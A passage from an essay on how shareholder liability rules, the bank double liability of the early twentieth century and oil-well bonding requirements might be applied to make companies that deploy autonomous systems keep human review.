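Other state laws do not seem to explain the result. Capital and reserve requirements were stricter in the limited-liability state in three pairs, looser in three, and equal or mixed in the other two. The quality of supervision and the restrictions on risky lending showed no consistent pattern either. When the researchers controlled for all these differences together, the gap in distress fell from 8.4 to 6.3 points. They attribute the drop to fitting five extra variables to only twelve states. That is probably part of the reason, but the small number of states also limits how strong the evidence is, even though the data cover thousands of banks.

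Riskier banks might also have chosen state charters for the limited liability. To test this, Aldunate and colleagues looked only at banks with no more than 80% of the capital they would have needed for a national charter. These banks couldn't easily have switched, and the gap was at least as large among them. It also grew to 10.3 points when the researchers left out banks in the big financial centres.

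### New York and New Jersey

Anderson and colleagues compared fewer banks, but under more similar rules. State banks that joined the Federal Reserve had to meet the same capital, reserve and branching requirements as national banks. State law still determined their shareholders' liability, which was double in New York and limited in New Jersey.

The researchers used 302 banks outside the larger cities in the Federal Reserve district that covered New York and northern New Jersey. Only 58 of them, the New Jersey state banks, had limited liability. The researchers measured how these banks differed from New Jersey's national banks, then subtracted the difference between state and national banks in New York, where both had double liability. This removes any effect of being a state bank, as long as that effect was the same in both states.

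The researchers found no statistically significant difference between limited-liability and double-liability banks in cash or owners' capital as a share of assets from December 1925 to June 1929. If anything, the estimates suggest that limited-liability banks held slightly more of both. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, but the results make a large one unlikely. At the lower limits of the 95% confidence intervals, limited-liability banks' cash ratios would be about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and their capital ratios about an eighth of a standard deviation lower.

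Before the Depression, when few people worried about bank failures, deposits grew at similar rates under limited and double liability. Once the Depression began, deposits at limited-liability banks shrank by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months, after allowing for each bank's size, age, cash and capital and for local conditions. The median bank in the sample was losing 2.79% every six months, so the effect roughly doubled the normal rate of loss. Limited-liability banks were also about 8 percentage points more likely to lose deposits in any six-month period.

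Interest rates suggest that depositors noticed the difference in protection even in good times. In 1925 and 1927, most of New Jersey's national banks paid a maximum of 2% on deposits, while nearly all the state banks in the study paid up to 4%. A gap of 1.63 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for cash, capital and other bank characteristics. Some of that gap may reflect differences between state and national banks other than liability, because the figures cover only New Jersey, where every limited-liability bank in the study was a state bank.

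Limited-liability banks did not cause the withdrawals by cutting interest rates to shed deposits. Between December 1929 and December 1931, their average maximum rate fell by only half a point, to 3.49%, while the national banks' rate fell by a full point, to 1.50%. The limited-liability banks lost more deposits despite paying higher rates.

### Why depositors left

Anderson and colleagues see the withdrawals as market discipline. Two banks with the same cash, capital and size should look equally safe, so if depositors leave the one with limited liability faster, it is presumably because they have more to lose there. On this view, double liability made depositors complacent, which could explain why double-liability banks were no more cautious before the crash.

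Aldunate and colleagues reply that limited-liability banks lost more deposits because they were in worse condition. A depositor who heard that a bank's borrowers had stopped paying would want to withdraw their money under either liability rule, and that information wouldn't appear in a ratio of cash to assets. They add that balance sheets can show withdrawals only at banks that were still open, so the figures leave out the banks in the worst trouble, which had already closed.

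The failure records fit this second explanation better. Most of the extra closures among limited-liability banks came from bad loans, whereas withdrawals should have caused most of them if these banks had been just as sound but had more nervous depositors. The evidence is not decisive, because a bank facing withdrawals may have to sell good assets at a loss and call in loans that borrowers would otherwise have repaid. Both explanations may also be partly right, since depositors can leave a bank because it is weak and leave sooner because nobody will make up their losses.

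Anderson and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the loss of market discipline may have cancelled out the benefit of giving owners more to lose. They base this on finding no difference in cash and capital before the Depression. But banks with similar balance sheets evidently did not carry similar risks. Aldunate and colleagues, using a sample many times larger, found no difference in similar ratios in 1928, and the limited-liability banks still got into more trouble afterwards.

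The size of the withdrawals is uncertain as well. An extra 2.75 points every half-year adds up to roughly 16 points over three years, but in the wider sample of state banks, the surviving limited-liability banks lost only about 4.5 points more than the others over four years, a gap that could easily be chance. In New York and northern New Jersey, one of the eight pairs in that sample, 28.7% of the limited-liability banks got into trouble, compared with 23.7% of the double-liability ones. This also suggests that double liability made banks safer, but it is weak evidence by itself.

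Both versions of the earlier paper came before this criticism, so neither answers it. Anderson, Barth and Choi kept the same design and main estimates in the revised version, *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?* (2020). They added that the argument still matters in a country with deposit insurance, because more than 40% of American deposits were uninsured.

For autonomous systems, the loss of monitoring should do least to offset the benefit of greater shareholder liability when the victims are outsiders. A robotaxi company's lenders and business customers might watch it less closely if its shareholders are liable for more. A pedestrian won't become less watchful for that reason and, unlike a bank depositor, has no money to withdraw from the company. Limited liability also does the most damage to a firm's incentives when the firm harms outsiders.

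### Why the leverage results conflict

Mitchener and Richardson found that double liability reduced bank leverage, but Bodenhorn found that it increased leverage. Mitchener and Richardson compared states before and after they changed their liability laws, using totals for all the state banks in each state from 1910 to 1955. Banks in limited-liability states had about 72 cents more in assets per dollar of capital, at a time when a typical bank of the 1920s had about seven dollars. The gap was about 50 cents when they controlled for the leverage of national banks in the same state.

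They also found that double liability let a bank survive larger losses on its loans. In the 1920s a typical bank's capital equalled about 20% of its loans, and double liability raised that figure by about 1.7 percentage points.

Bodenhorn studied how bank leverage changed when states first adopted stricter liability rules. After double liability took effect in New York in 1850, banks there had $2.84 of assets per dollar of capital, up from $2.43 three years earlier. In New Jersey, where the rules for existing banks had not changed, the figure rose only from $2.44 to $2.56. Bodenhorn estimates that double liability raised leverage by about 25 cents per dollar of capital, or 10% of New York's earlier level, and a comparison with Pennsylvania gives almost the same estimate. In the early 1830s Rhode Island replaced a weak form of double liability with unlimited liability, and its banks' leverage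 rose by 20 cents relative to Maine's. The estimates for both states shrank and became much less certain when Bodenhorn allowed for differences between towns.

Higher leverage under double liability need not mean more risk to depositors. Bodenhorn writes true leverage as

A ÷ (K + ραK)

where A is the bank's assets, K its capital, ρ the chance that shareholders will have to pay an assessment, and α the fraction they are likely to pay. The term ραK is the money that depositors expect from shareholders, which never appears on the balance sheet.

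Suppose a New York bank with $100,000 of capital expands its assets from $243,000 to $267,000 after the state introduces double liability. Its measured leverage rises from 2.43 to 2.67. Suppose also that depositors value the shareholders' promise at $10,000, or ten cents per dollar of possible assessments, because an assessment might never happen and some shareholders wouldn't pay. If that $10,000 is counted as capital, the bank's true leverage is still 2.43. The depositors are no worse off, but the bank is slightly more fragile. It can lose a smaller share of its assets before it fails, because the shareholders' money arrives only afterwards.

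Studies of banks in other countries have found a similar pattern. Bodenhorn cites a 1995 study by Lewis Evans and Neil Quigley, who found that Scottish banks with unlimited liability had capital-to-deposit ratios 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower than limited-liability banks. He also cites research on Canadian banks that reached a similar conclusion about double liability.

The American findings also cover different events. New York's banks in 1850 had to persuade uninsured depositors to trust them, and double liability helped them do it. Most of the changes Mitchener and Richardson studied were repeals in the 1930s, when many banks gave up double liability and joined federal deposit insurance at the same time. Insured depositors had little reason to care how much a bank borrowed. Mitchener and Richardson found that leverage was especially high in states that made limited-liability banks join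 the insurance scheme, so insurance probably caused some of the increase in leverage. National banks are also a weaker comparison group after 1937, when most of them gave up double liability too.

Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) compares Mississippi, which adopted double liability in 1914, with neighbouring Alabama, which didn't. Mississippi's banks became more leveraged, but the state introduced deposit insurance and overhauled its banking rules at the same time, which makes the effect of double liability hard to isolate.

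Aldunate and colleagues found no overall effect on leverage in 1928, which isn't surprising given how many influences pushed in opposite directions. Across their eight pairs, liabilities as a share of assets ranged from 3.3 percentage points lower at limited-liability banks than at double-liability banks to 4.7 points higher, and the average difference was close to zero. A leverage ratio is not enough to determine whether double liability made banks safer.

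### Other evidence on volatility and failure

The studies of volatility are small, and their results conflict. In *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (1998), Benjamin Esty studied 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early twentieth century and found larger swings in the value of both assets and shares under limited liability. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson studied about 40 traded New York City banks in *Bank Capital and Portfolio Management* (2004). Aldunate and colleagues say the article found smaller swings in asset values under limited liability between 1929 and 1933, but Bodenhorn lists it among those that found less risk under double liability. Because these accounts conflict and the sample is small and limited to one city, the article shouldn't count for much on either side.

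More researchers have studied bank failures, and Aldunate and colleagues summarize their results. Grossman's 2001 article used state-level data from 1892 to 1930. He found that limited-liability states had more failures in normal times, as Sherman would have expected, but fewer during banking crises, especially in 1930. Tyler Goodspeed's *Skin in the Game* (2019) reports the opposite pattern for banks before 1863. Limited-liability banks were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 and slightly less likely to fail in calmer years, though the difference in calmer years could be due to chance.

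Grossman's result for 1930 is the most serious conflict with the study of neighbouring states, possibly because bank panics in the Depression were strongly regional. A comparison of whole states across the country can easily mix the effects of the liability rule with those of local troubles. The study of neighbouring states used matched pairs to avoid this. It also covers 1931 and 1932, the worst years of the crisis, which Grossman's figures do not reach.

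In a 2005 study of American counties from 1929 to 1933, Kris Mitchener found no significant link between shareholders' liability and bank suspensions. This conflicts less with the matched pairs than it seems to, because Aldunate and colleagues also found no significant difference in suspensions alone. They found one only when they added banks that disappeared through takeovers.

Evidence from abroad is more limited. John Turner's 2014 history of British banking links limited liability with more bank failures in the nineteenth century, but its evidence is qualitative. Christopher Colvin (2018) found that the liability rule made almost no difference to small Dutch business banks in the crisis of the 1920s. Those banks had chosen their own liability rules, so the cautious ones may have chosen the same rule.

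### How much safer

Double liability probably made American state banks safer during the Depression. The best estimate is that about 29 in every 100 double-liability banks got into serious trouble, compared with 37 of 100 similar banks with limited liability. The matched study deserves the most weight because it follows individual banks, compares neighbouring banks of similar size and counts takeovers as well as closures. But it relies on twelve states, and the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 8 percentage points.

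Even on that estimate, more than a quarter of double-liability banks got into trouble. The rule reduced the danger but fell far short of the complete safety Sherman had expected.

The evidence that double liability made banks safer in ordinary times is much weaker. Grossman found fewer failures under double liability, but Goodspeed found no clear difference, and Anderson and colleagues saw no sign of extra caution in banks' accounts from the late 1920s. Owners might have behaved differently only once their banks were in danger, or they might have been making safer loans all along, which became visible only when borrowers stopped paying.

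## Who must bear the extra liability for it to work

Double liability applied to all of a bank's shareholders, including those who had never seen its books. This mattered less in small banks, where the president often owned a large block of the shares and approved the loans himself. In a large modern company, the managers who decide whether to keep human review may own very little stock, and most shareholders will never hear about the decision. If extra liability made banks safer mainly by threatening the people who ran them, imposing it on ordinary shareholders might do much less to make companies that run autonomous systems safer.

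### Bankers whose wives' property was safe

The best evidence comes from a change in marriage law. Before the 1840s, when a woman in New England married, her husband became the owner of her movable property and received the income from any land she owned. His creditors could take both. Between 1844 and 1862 all six New England states passed Married Women's Property Acts, which protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The acts applied only to couples who married afterwards.

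Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used these acts to study the region's national banks from 1867 to 1880. Every shareholder in these banks had double liability, but some presidents' households had more to lose than others. Suppose a president has $10,000 of shares at par and $5,000 of other property, and his wife has $20,000 of her own. His bank fails, and the receiver assesses him for the full $10,000. The couple must pay all of it if they married before the act, but if they married after it, the receiver can get only the husband's $5,000.

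The presidents with this protection were about ten years younger on average than the others, and younger men may simply take more risks. But the states passed their acts in different years and men married at different ages, so the researchers could compare presidents in the same county who were about the same age and had first married at about the same age. Many protected presidents (45%, against 11% of the others) had remarried after a wife's death, an event they could hardly have planned. The study found no sign that men had timed their weddings to gain protection. Highly leveraged banks were slightly more likely to appoint protected presidents, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

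In 1873 the average bank had $1.34 of loans and securities for each dollar of capital. Banks with protected presidents had about 7 to 10 cents more, depending on the control variables. In comparisons of the same bank under different presidents, the gap was less than 5 cents and the evidence for it was weaker.

Before the Panic of 1873, banks run by protected presidents had no more overdue loans than other banks, but they also wrote fewer of them off. Writing off a loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, so a president who kept renewing a bad loan could go on collecting dividends while the loss grew. After the panic, examiners found that these banks had more loans above the legal limit for a single borrower and more mortgages, which a national bank could accept only as extra security for an existing debt.

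In the depression that followed, the banks with protected presidents lost about 5% more of their 1873 capital by 1877 than other banks did, and their deposits fell by about 13% more. Their higher leverage in 1873 explains only about 6% to 13% of these gaps, so most of the damage presumably came from the loans they chose and how they handled the crisis. The effects on leverage and losses were largest for presidents with richer wives. If men who married later had merely been bolder, their wives' wealth should have made little difference.

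Elijah Drew was one of these presidents. He started the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned 451 of its 3,000 shares. He had remarried in 1855, just after Massachusetts passed its act, and his wife was the only heir to a fortune of $250,000. Drew lent heavily to a man whose supposedly safe commercial paper turned out to depend on real estate speculation in Houston, and he replaced overdue notes with new ones. The man defaulted in January 1877, and depositors ran on the bank. The comptroller's office claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly under double liability and partly because he had personally guaranteed many of the bank's loans, but it collected nothing. Drew's main asset was a hotel with more debt than it was worth. His wife had first promised to help save his good name, but she changed her mind when she learned how much the bank had lost.

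As Drew's guarantees show, presidents could owe money for reasons other than double liability, so the study measures the effect of a president's personal exposure in general. Among the hundred or so presidents whose shareholdings are known, the median owned 12% of the bank, so other people held most of the shares. Those shareholders faced double liability too, but it wasn't enough to make them restrain the president. Examiners complained that directors rarely came to meetings, and one described a bank's board as "almost dummies". Every bank in the study had double liability, so the study can't show how much worse things would have been if the passive shareholders had faced no extra liability.

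More cautious bankers might have turned away good businesses. Koudijs and colleagues tested this on a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. They looked at the use of steam engines, which required a large investment up front. Manufacturers were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether protected presidents controlled that capital. This is weak evidence, because the researchers could control for few other influences and steam is only one kind of investment, but it does not support the idea that shielding bankers from losses helped local industry.

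### Closing early in California

In *Choosing To Fail*, Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026) studied bank closures during and after the Panic of 1893. They compared national banks, which had double liability, with California's state banks, which had unlimited liability. They also matched the state banks' presidents to census records to see how much each had at stake.

At the state banks, the usual signs of weakness predicted forced liquidations but not voluntary closures, which depended on how much the managers stood to lose, how wealthy they were and how risky the local economy was. This suggests that managers with a lot at stake closed their banks in an orderly way before they were forced to. At the national banks, voluntary and forced closures looked more alike, and the managers' personal exposure mattered less.

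Macey and Miller argued that thousands of national banks closed voluntarily because of double liability, but they could not show from their counts why the owners closed them. The California study links early closure to what the managers had to lose. That link is weaker under double liability, the rule that applied to national banks, so Macey and Miller's explanation is less convincing for those banks than for California's.

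Unlimited liability also had a drawback in California, because it made lending shrink more in downturns. In New England, by contrast, the banks with less exposed presidents cut lending more after the panic. These results are compatible, because a reckless bank has to cut back after it makes losses, while owners with unlimited liability may cut back early to avoid any. A hospital group whose owners had unlimited liability might switch off a useful diagnostic system at the first sign of trouble, and some patients would be worse off.

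Shares and extra liability also seem to affect managers differently. In comments on *CEO Ownership, Risk Management, and Bank Runs at Unlimited Liability Banks*, Indarte discusses an earlier study of California's state banks. At banks whose presidents had one standard deviation more extra liability, the unsecured share of loans was 13 percentage points lower. The president's ordinary investment in the bank had less effect before the panic. Indarte suggests that a risky loan can raise the value of a president's shares in the short run, while extra liability matters only if the bank fails.

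These figures don't prove that liability made the presidents careful. Indarte points out that cautious presidents may have been willing to accept more liability because their banks were already safe, which would exaggerate the effect. Men who enjoyed risk may also have sought banks where they had more at stake, which would hide some of the effect. New England's marriage acts avoid much of this problem because few presidents chose their exposure.

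The difference between owning shares and bearing liability matters for technology companies because they often pay their executives in stock. An executive with $10 million of stock can lose all of it if an autonomous system fails badly, but may gain much more if the company grows quickly by deploying the system without review. Stock alone therefore does little to put executives in the position of a California bank president.

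There is less evidence about managers outside banking. Koudijs and colleagues cite a 2017 study by David Schoenherr of a change in South Korean bankruptcy law that let managers keep their jobs after their firm went bankrupt. Firms took more risks after the change. The threat of losing a job also gives managers a personal stake in the firm's failure, and it doesn't depend on a court collecting money from them.

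### When the owners are not the managers

The bargain between shareholders and creditors described in Wilson and Kane's *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* is cheap for shareholders who run the bank, because they can control the risk they guarantee. It is expensive for someone who inherited a few shares and has never met the bank's president. Anderson, Choi and Rhee (2024), whose draft Indarte discussed, cite a later article by Kane and Wilson, along with Macey and Miller, for the view that double liability worked less well in the 1920s and 1930s because share ownership had spread.

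Wider ownership can't have removed the effect entirely, because double-liability state banks still got into less trouble than their neighbours during the Depression. But it may have weakened it, so the results from small banks with dominant presidents probably overstate the effect double liability would have in a large public company.

Suppose the chief executive of the $20 million firm in the earlier example owns 15% of its shares and has $12 million in all, including those shares. Human review costs the firm $1 million a year, so it costs her $150,000. Review lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident by 1.5 percentage points, so it pays for her if she would lose at least $10 million in an accident ($150,000 ÷ 0.015).

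| Rule | Most the chief executive can lose | Value of review to her, per year | Her share of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $3 million | $45,000 | $150,000 |
| Double liability | $6 million | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Proportionate share of all the harm | $12 million | $180,000 | $150,000 |
| The same, with $4 million in her husband's name | $8 million | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Under the third rule her share of the harm is $15 million, but she has only $12 million. That is just enough to make review worthwhile. If $4 million of it is out of her creditors' reach, as it was for the protected bankers of New England, she would drop review again. (The table assumes that a court can collect everything else she owns, and leaves out her job and reputation.)

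Lawmakers could make managers liable instead of shareholders. Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, argues that they should seriously consider holding top officers responsible for the harm their companies do. Hansmann and Kraakman expect this to work badly when the possible harm is large and insurance is unavailable. A hired manager who owns no shares pays nothing towards review but could lose her house after an accident, so she may demand far more safety than is worthwhile, or resign. The firm may also find someone with little to lose who will run a very dangerous business for a very high salary. A company could also remove its executives' exposure by buying them liability insurance.

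*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) proposes a federal law that would make whoever controls a company liable for the harm it wrongfully causes. Liability would fall on the person in control at the time of the wrongful act, even if the harm appeared later or that person owned no shares. The proposal comes closer to what worked in New England, and it would cover every company or similar entity doing business in the United States, including AI companies. Victims could usually recover through one lawsuit instead of thousands. But a controller's wealth is also limited, and the rule would presumably be least effective where ownership is so scattered that nobody clearly controls the company.

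### Hansmann and Kraakman's rule for accidents

Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for debts to lenders, suppliers and others who deal with a company by choice. For accidents and other wrongs, each shareholder would owe a share of the unpaid damages proportional to their holding.

Shareholders could each be liable for the whole amount, as partners in an ordinary partnership are, or only in proportion to the share of the company they own. Suppose a hotel fire causes $200 million more in damage than the hotel company can pay, and the only rich shareholder owns 5%. She would owe $200 million under the partnership rule but $10 million under proportionate liability. The partnership rule would protect victims better, but investors would have to keep checking how rich their fellow shareholders were, as Easterbrook and Fischel feared. Proportionate liability avoids this problem because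 what each shareholder owes doesn't depend on the others' wealth.

Shares can be sold quickly, so the rule must also specify which shareholders are liable. If liability falls on whoever owns the shares when a court gives judgment, shareholders can sell to people without money as soon as they hear about the accident. If it falls on whoever owned them when the harm occurred, shareholders can't escape by selling, but that date can be hard to identify when harm builds up over decades. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore assign liability to whoever owns the shares when victims file their claims or when managers learn that claims are very likely, whichever comes first. If the company dissolves before either happens and leaves no successor, its last shareholders are liable.

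The date would be easy to set after a robotaxi crash, but harder to set for a screening program that wrongly turned away patients for six years before anyone noticed. Shareholders who sold in the third year would owe nothing, although they had benefited from the savings of running the program without review. They would escape the cost completely only if the buyers hadn't known about the risk, since informed buyers would have paid less for the shares.

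The rule is also supposed to influence managers through share prices. Suppose someone has $5,000 invested in the $20 million firm. Dropping review saves her $250 a year and, under limited liability, adds only $75 a year to her expected losses. If she also had to pay her part of the $80 million shortfall, an accident would cost her $25,000, and dropping review would add $375 a year to her expected losses. The firm's shares should then fall if it drops review, so managers whose pay or jobs depend on the share price would have a reason to keep review.

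This works only if investors know about the change. They can easily find out that a bank has raised its leverage, but a deployer can keep the same number of reviewers while giving each ten times as many decisions to approve, and the change need not appear in its accounts. Hansmann and Kraakman expect investors with more at stake to demand more information about risk. They also argue that even if managers ignored their shareholders, investors would put less money into dangerous industries, so fewer dangerous firms would exist. That would help with the activity problem but do little to make each firm more careful.

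### Collecting the money and keeping investors

Extra liability can be hard to collect. Receivers recovered only about half of what they assessed on national bank shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman think modern courts could do better, because institutions hold much of the stock market and can pay. They calculate that if the harm was extreme, a small investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in a ruined company might have to pay $25,000, while an institution with 0.2% of its money there would lose 1% of its money. A court could also charge collection costs to any shareholder who contested the assessment and lost.

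The figures are reassuring as long as such failures are rare. If autonomous systems became common and many firms ran them without review, an investor could have to pay several times in a few years. But that is also when investors would most need a reason to ask firms about review.

The stock market could also undermine the rule even if nobody refused to pay. If American courts can't collect from certain foreign investors, dangerous companies are worth more to those investors than to anyone else, so those investors may end up owning the companies. LoPucki, who credits this objection to the law professor Joseph Grundfest, would require the people behind every company that does business in the United States to accept the authority of American courts, and would ban anyone with an unpaid judgment from doing business there. A ban would seriously threaten a global software company, but not an investor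 who had already decided to leave the market.

Companies can raise money even when their shareholders have unlimited liability. England had almost 1,000 joint-stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, and their owners had unlimited liability. California applied proportionate unlimited liability to companies in general, as well as banks, until 1931, and its economy still grew. These examples don't show how much more companies might have raised without such rules, and large accident claims against shareholders were rare at the time.

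### A replacement for par value

In August 2019 an Apple share cost $193.34 and had a par value of $0.00001, so under the old double liability rule shareholders would owe one cent for every thousand shares.

Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020), in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, propose extra liability for shareholders of banks and other financial firms that are so large or connected that a government would probably rescue them. Shareholders would become liable if such a firm received a substantial rescue or went into a special liquidation. The amount they owed would depend on the average share price over the year ending one month before the failure, so that a last-minute crash would not wipe out the liability.

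The liability would also depend on how much damage the firm could do to others. Romano and colleagues measure this with DebtRank, a score from 0 to 1 for the fraction of the financial system that a firm's distress would affect. In their example, a $100 share in a firm with a score of 0.6 carries a liability of $160. It isn't entirely clear whether shareholders would owe $160 on top of their lost investment or only the extra $60. The formula suggests $160, but they also write that a firm with a score of 0.5 would expose its shareholders to five times as much liability as one with a score of 0.1, which is true only of the extra part.

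Everyone who owned shares in the twelve months before the failure would pay according to how long they had held them, so selling a week before it would save very little. A rich investor might instead transfer the shares to someone with no money. To discourage this, the plan would charge the investor three times the liability if the recipient reported the arrangement, and give the recipient two-thirds of the money. Shareholders could also reduce their liability by putting more capital into the firm. If the law required capital equal to 8% of the firm's assets, holding 12% would halve the liability and 16% would eliminate it.

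Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra proposed limiting the extra liability to insiders, meaning top managers and shareholders with stakes above 5%. Shareholders with 2% to 5% would also be liable unless they gave up their votes. Romano and colleagues object that investors would stay below the thresholds or stop voting, which would leave either no large owners or a few with too much power. They would rather make all shareholders liable and rely on big institutional investors to monitor the managers.

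That may be realistic for a few dozen giant banks, but it is less so for the thousands of companies that could deploy autonomous systems. In March 2016 the fund manager Fidelity held more than 5% of each of 1,309 companies around the world, and it could hardly have checked how carefully each one supervised its software. Shareholders could also insure themselves against the liability, as Romano and colleagues expect many to do. The insurer would then have a reason to watch the firm, but the shareholders would have less reason to do so.

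The plan would not give owners of the $20 million firm enough financial reason to keep human review, even if its shares were worth the full $20 million and every shareholder paid. At the highest score, shareholders would owe another $20 million or $40 million, depending on how one reads the formula. Review would then be worth $600,000 or $900,000 a year to the owners, less than the $1 million it costs. Romano and colleagues meant the extra liability only to offset the expectation of a rescue, not to make shareholders pay for all the harm. A version for autonomous systems would need a higher ceiling, a measure of the harm a particular system could do, and a substitute for share price when a company isn't publicly traded. That harm is harder to estimate than the debts between banks.

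### Subsidiaries, contractors and harm that courts ignore

Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would work best against thinly funded subsidiaries. In the earlier example, the $500 million parent company is its subsidiary's only shareholder, so it would owe the whole $80 million shortfall, instead of at most $20 million under double liability. It has the money, there are no other shareholders to collect from, and it can order the subsidiary to keep human review. Akey and Appel's toxic-emissions study suggests that parent companies do respond to this kind of liability.

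A parent company could respond by selling the risky work to somebody else. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a Texas oil trader who offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel, so that he would be liable for any spill. He planned to sell his American property and move to Switzerland with his family. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that there are enough such people to take over whole industries, particularly where a business needs specialized factories that lenders won't accept as security. Tankers, trucks and hotels are easier to transfer to such people because lenders can resell them.

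Some autonomous systems may be even easier to run through a company with few assets. A company that runs one on rented computers needs little capital, so a hospital or a delivery firm could hire a contractor with almost nothing to lose. Extended liability would then fall on the contractor's owners, who might have no more money than the contractor. For oil tankers, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest making the companies that produce or receive the oil liable too, or requiring every ship to carry substantial insurance. The first remedy would be easy to apply to automation by making the hospital liable alongside its contractor.

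None of these rules helps when the law doesn't recognize the harm. Romano and colleagues point out that American courts generally award nothing to people who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage. They give this as a reason why unlimited liability for accidents would do little about bank failures, and it also applies to some automation failures. If an autonomous scheduling system shut down a port for a week, factories across the country might run out of parts and have no claim against the port or its shareholders. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would have a claim, and so would a patient whom a triage program had negligently sent home.

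## Bonds posted before a system is put to use

A firm posts a bond before it starts operating, so whether its shareholders are poor, scattered or moving abroad matters much less than under extended liability. The best evidence on how bonds change behaviour comes from oil and gas companies, which often have to post one to guarantee that they will plug their wells. Plugging means sealing a well at the end of its life so that it doesn't leak methane or pollute groundwater.

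### Cash, letters of credit and surety bonds

A bill in the Texas legislature, Zwiener's *H.B. No. 3044*, lists a bond, a letter of credit and a cash deposit as the main kinds of security that the state accepts from oil companies.

With a cash deposit, the state holds the company's money and can keep it to pay for plugging if the company abandons a well. If the company does the plugging itself, the state checks the work and then returns the deposit. Arscott (2025), in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, sets out the drawbacks on behalf of New Mexico's independent producers. A company needs the full sum on the first day and gives up what it could have earned on the money, which he puts at 10% a year or more. It also has to pay for the plugging from other funds, because it can't use the deposit.

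A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount when the state presents a valid demand. The company keeps its cash but pays the bank a fee, and must repay whatever the bank pays the state. The promise ends when the letter expires or the state gives it up.

A surety bond works in a similar way, but the promise comes from a surety company, usually part of an insurance group. (Catastrophe bonds and "AI risk bonds" are investments that outsiders buy, not deposits or guarantees of this kind.)

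### How a surety differs from an insurer

An insurer sets its premiums to cover the claims it expects to pay, whereas a surety hopes to lose nothing, because the firm has to reimburse it for any claims it pays. The surety is therefore mainly concerned, like a bank making a loan, with whether the firm will have the money to repay it.

That works well if the firm is still solvent after the bond pays out. If the same failure ruins the firm, the surety's right to recover is worth very little. A surety that expects this can charge for the likely loss, as an insurer would, demand collateral, or refuse to issue the bond. Demanding collateral later may not work. Sine (2026), in *Insurers denied $105 million in collateral from Texas oil driller*, reports that a federal judge denied two sureties the collateral they sought from a Houston company. Such decisions give sureties a reason to ask for collateral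 at the start, when a small firm is least able to provide it.

Suppose the $20 million firm in the running example has to provide a $50 million surety bond. A $100 million accident would use up all its assets, so the surety would expect to recover nothing. Without human review, the accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the bond would cost the surety $1 million a year on average. With review, it would cost $250,000. If the premium reflects that difference, review saves the firm $750,000 a year in premiums, on top of the $300,000 it was already worth to the firm. Review is then worth $1.05 million a year, slightly more than it costs, so the firm keeps it.

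If the surety charges every deployer the same premium, review is still worth only $300,000 to the firm. Victims of an accident could claim another $50 million, but the firm would have no additional reason to prevent one.

A cash deposit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of how safe the firm is. If the owners deposit another $50 million of their own, they have $70 million to lose and review is again worth $1.05 million a year. The deposit has to be new money, because if the firm just moves $15 million of its existing $20 million into it, the owners have no more to lose than before. That would at least stop them from pledging the $15 million to a lender, as they did in the earlier example, where pledging it cut the value of review to $75,000 a year.

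At Arscott's 10% rate for small oil companies, a $50 million deposit would cost the owners $5 million a year, five times the cost of review. Interest on the deposit would offset some of that, and the rate may not suit other firms. But even at a net cost of 3%, the deposit would cost the owners $1.5 million a year, more than the $1 million review it is meant to encourage.

### The Texas requirement of 2002

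Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made all its oil and gas operators provide a bond or similar security. The law passed in June 2001 and took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm first registered, and firms couldn't change it. In September 2002, a firm that renewed in April therefore already had a bond while one that renewed in January did not, although both faced the same oil price.

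Most of these firms were tiny. Four-fifths had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000 (in 2010 dollars). Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February:

| Firms by output | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
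| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, the requirement raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. A comparison with Louisiana, which made no such change, gives 7.5 points, so a national slump is an unlikely explanation. The low exit figures for 2003 suggest that some of the firms that left in 2002 would have left soon anyway.

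The small firms that remained produced less. Among the smallest four-fifths of firms, output fell by about 5% when a firm became subject to the requirement. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect on output.

In the year of the change, the smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases to unrelated operators, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. For their more productive leases, the figure rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The largest firms transferred leases at their usual rate. Most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

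That last result bears on the activity problem. In Akey and Appel's pollution study, liability affected care but not output. In Texas, both responded.

### Better conduct and the loss of the worst firms

The clearest environmental improvement was in orphan wells, which are unplugged wells with no remaining responsible operator. Boomhower found about 9 orphan wells for every 100 leases among small firms that left the industry in the three years before March 2003, and about 3 among those that left in the following three years. The rate for large firms was below 2 in both periods. Statewide, new orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

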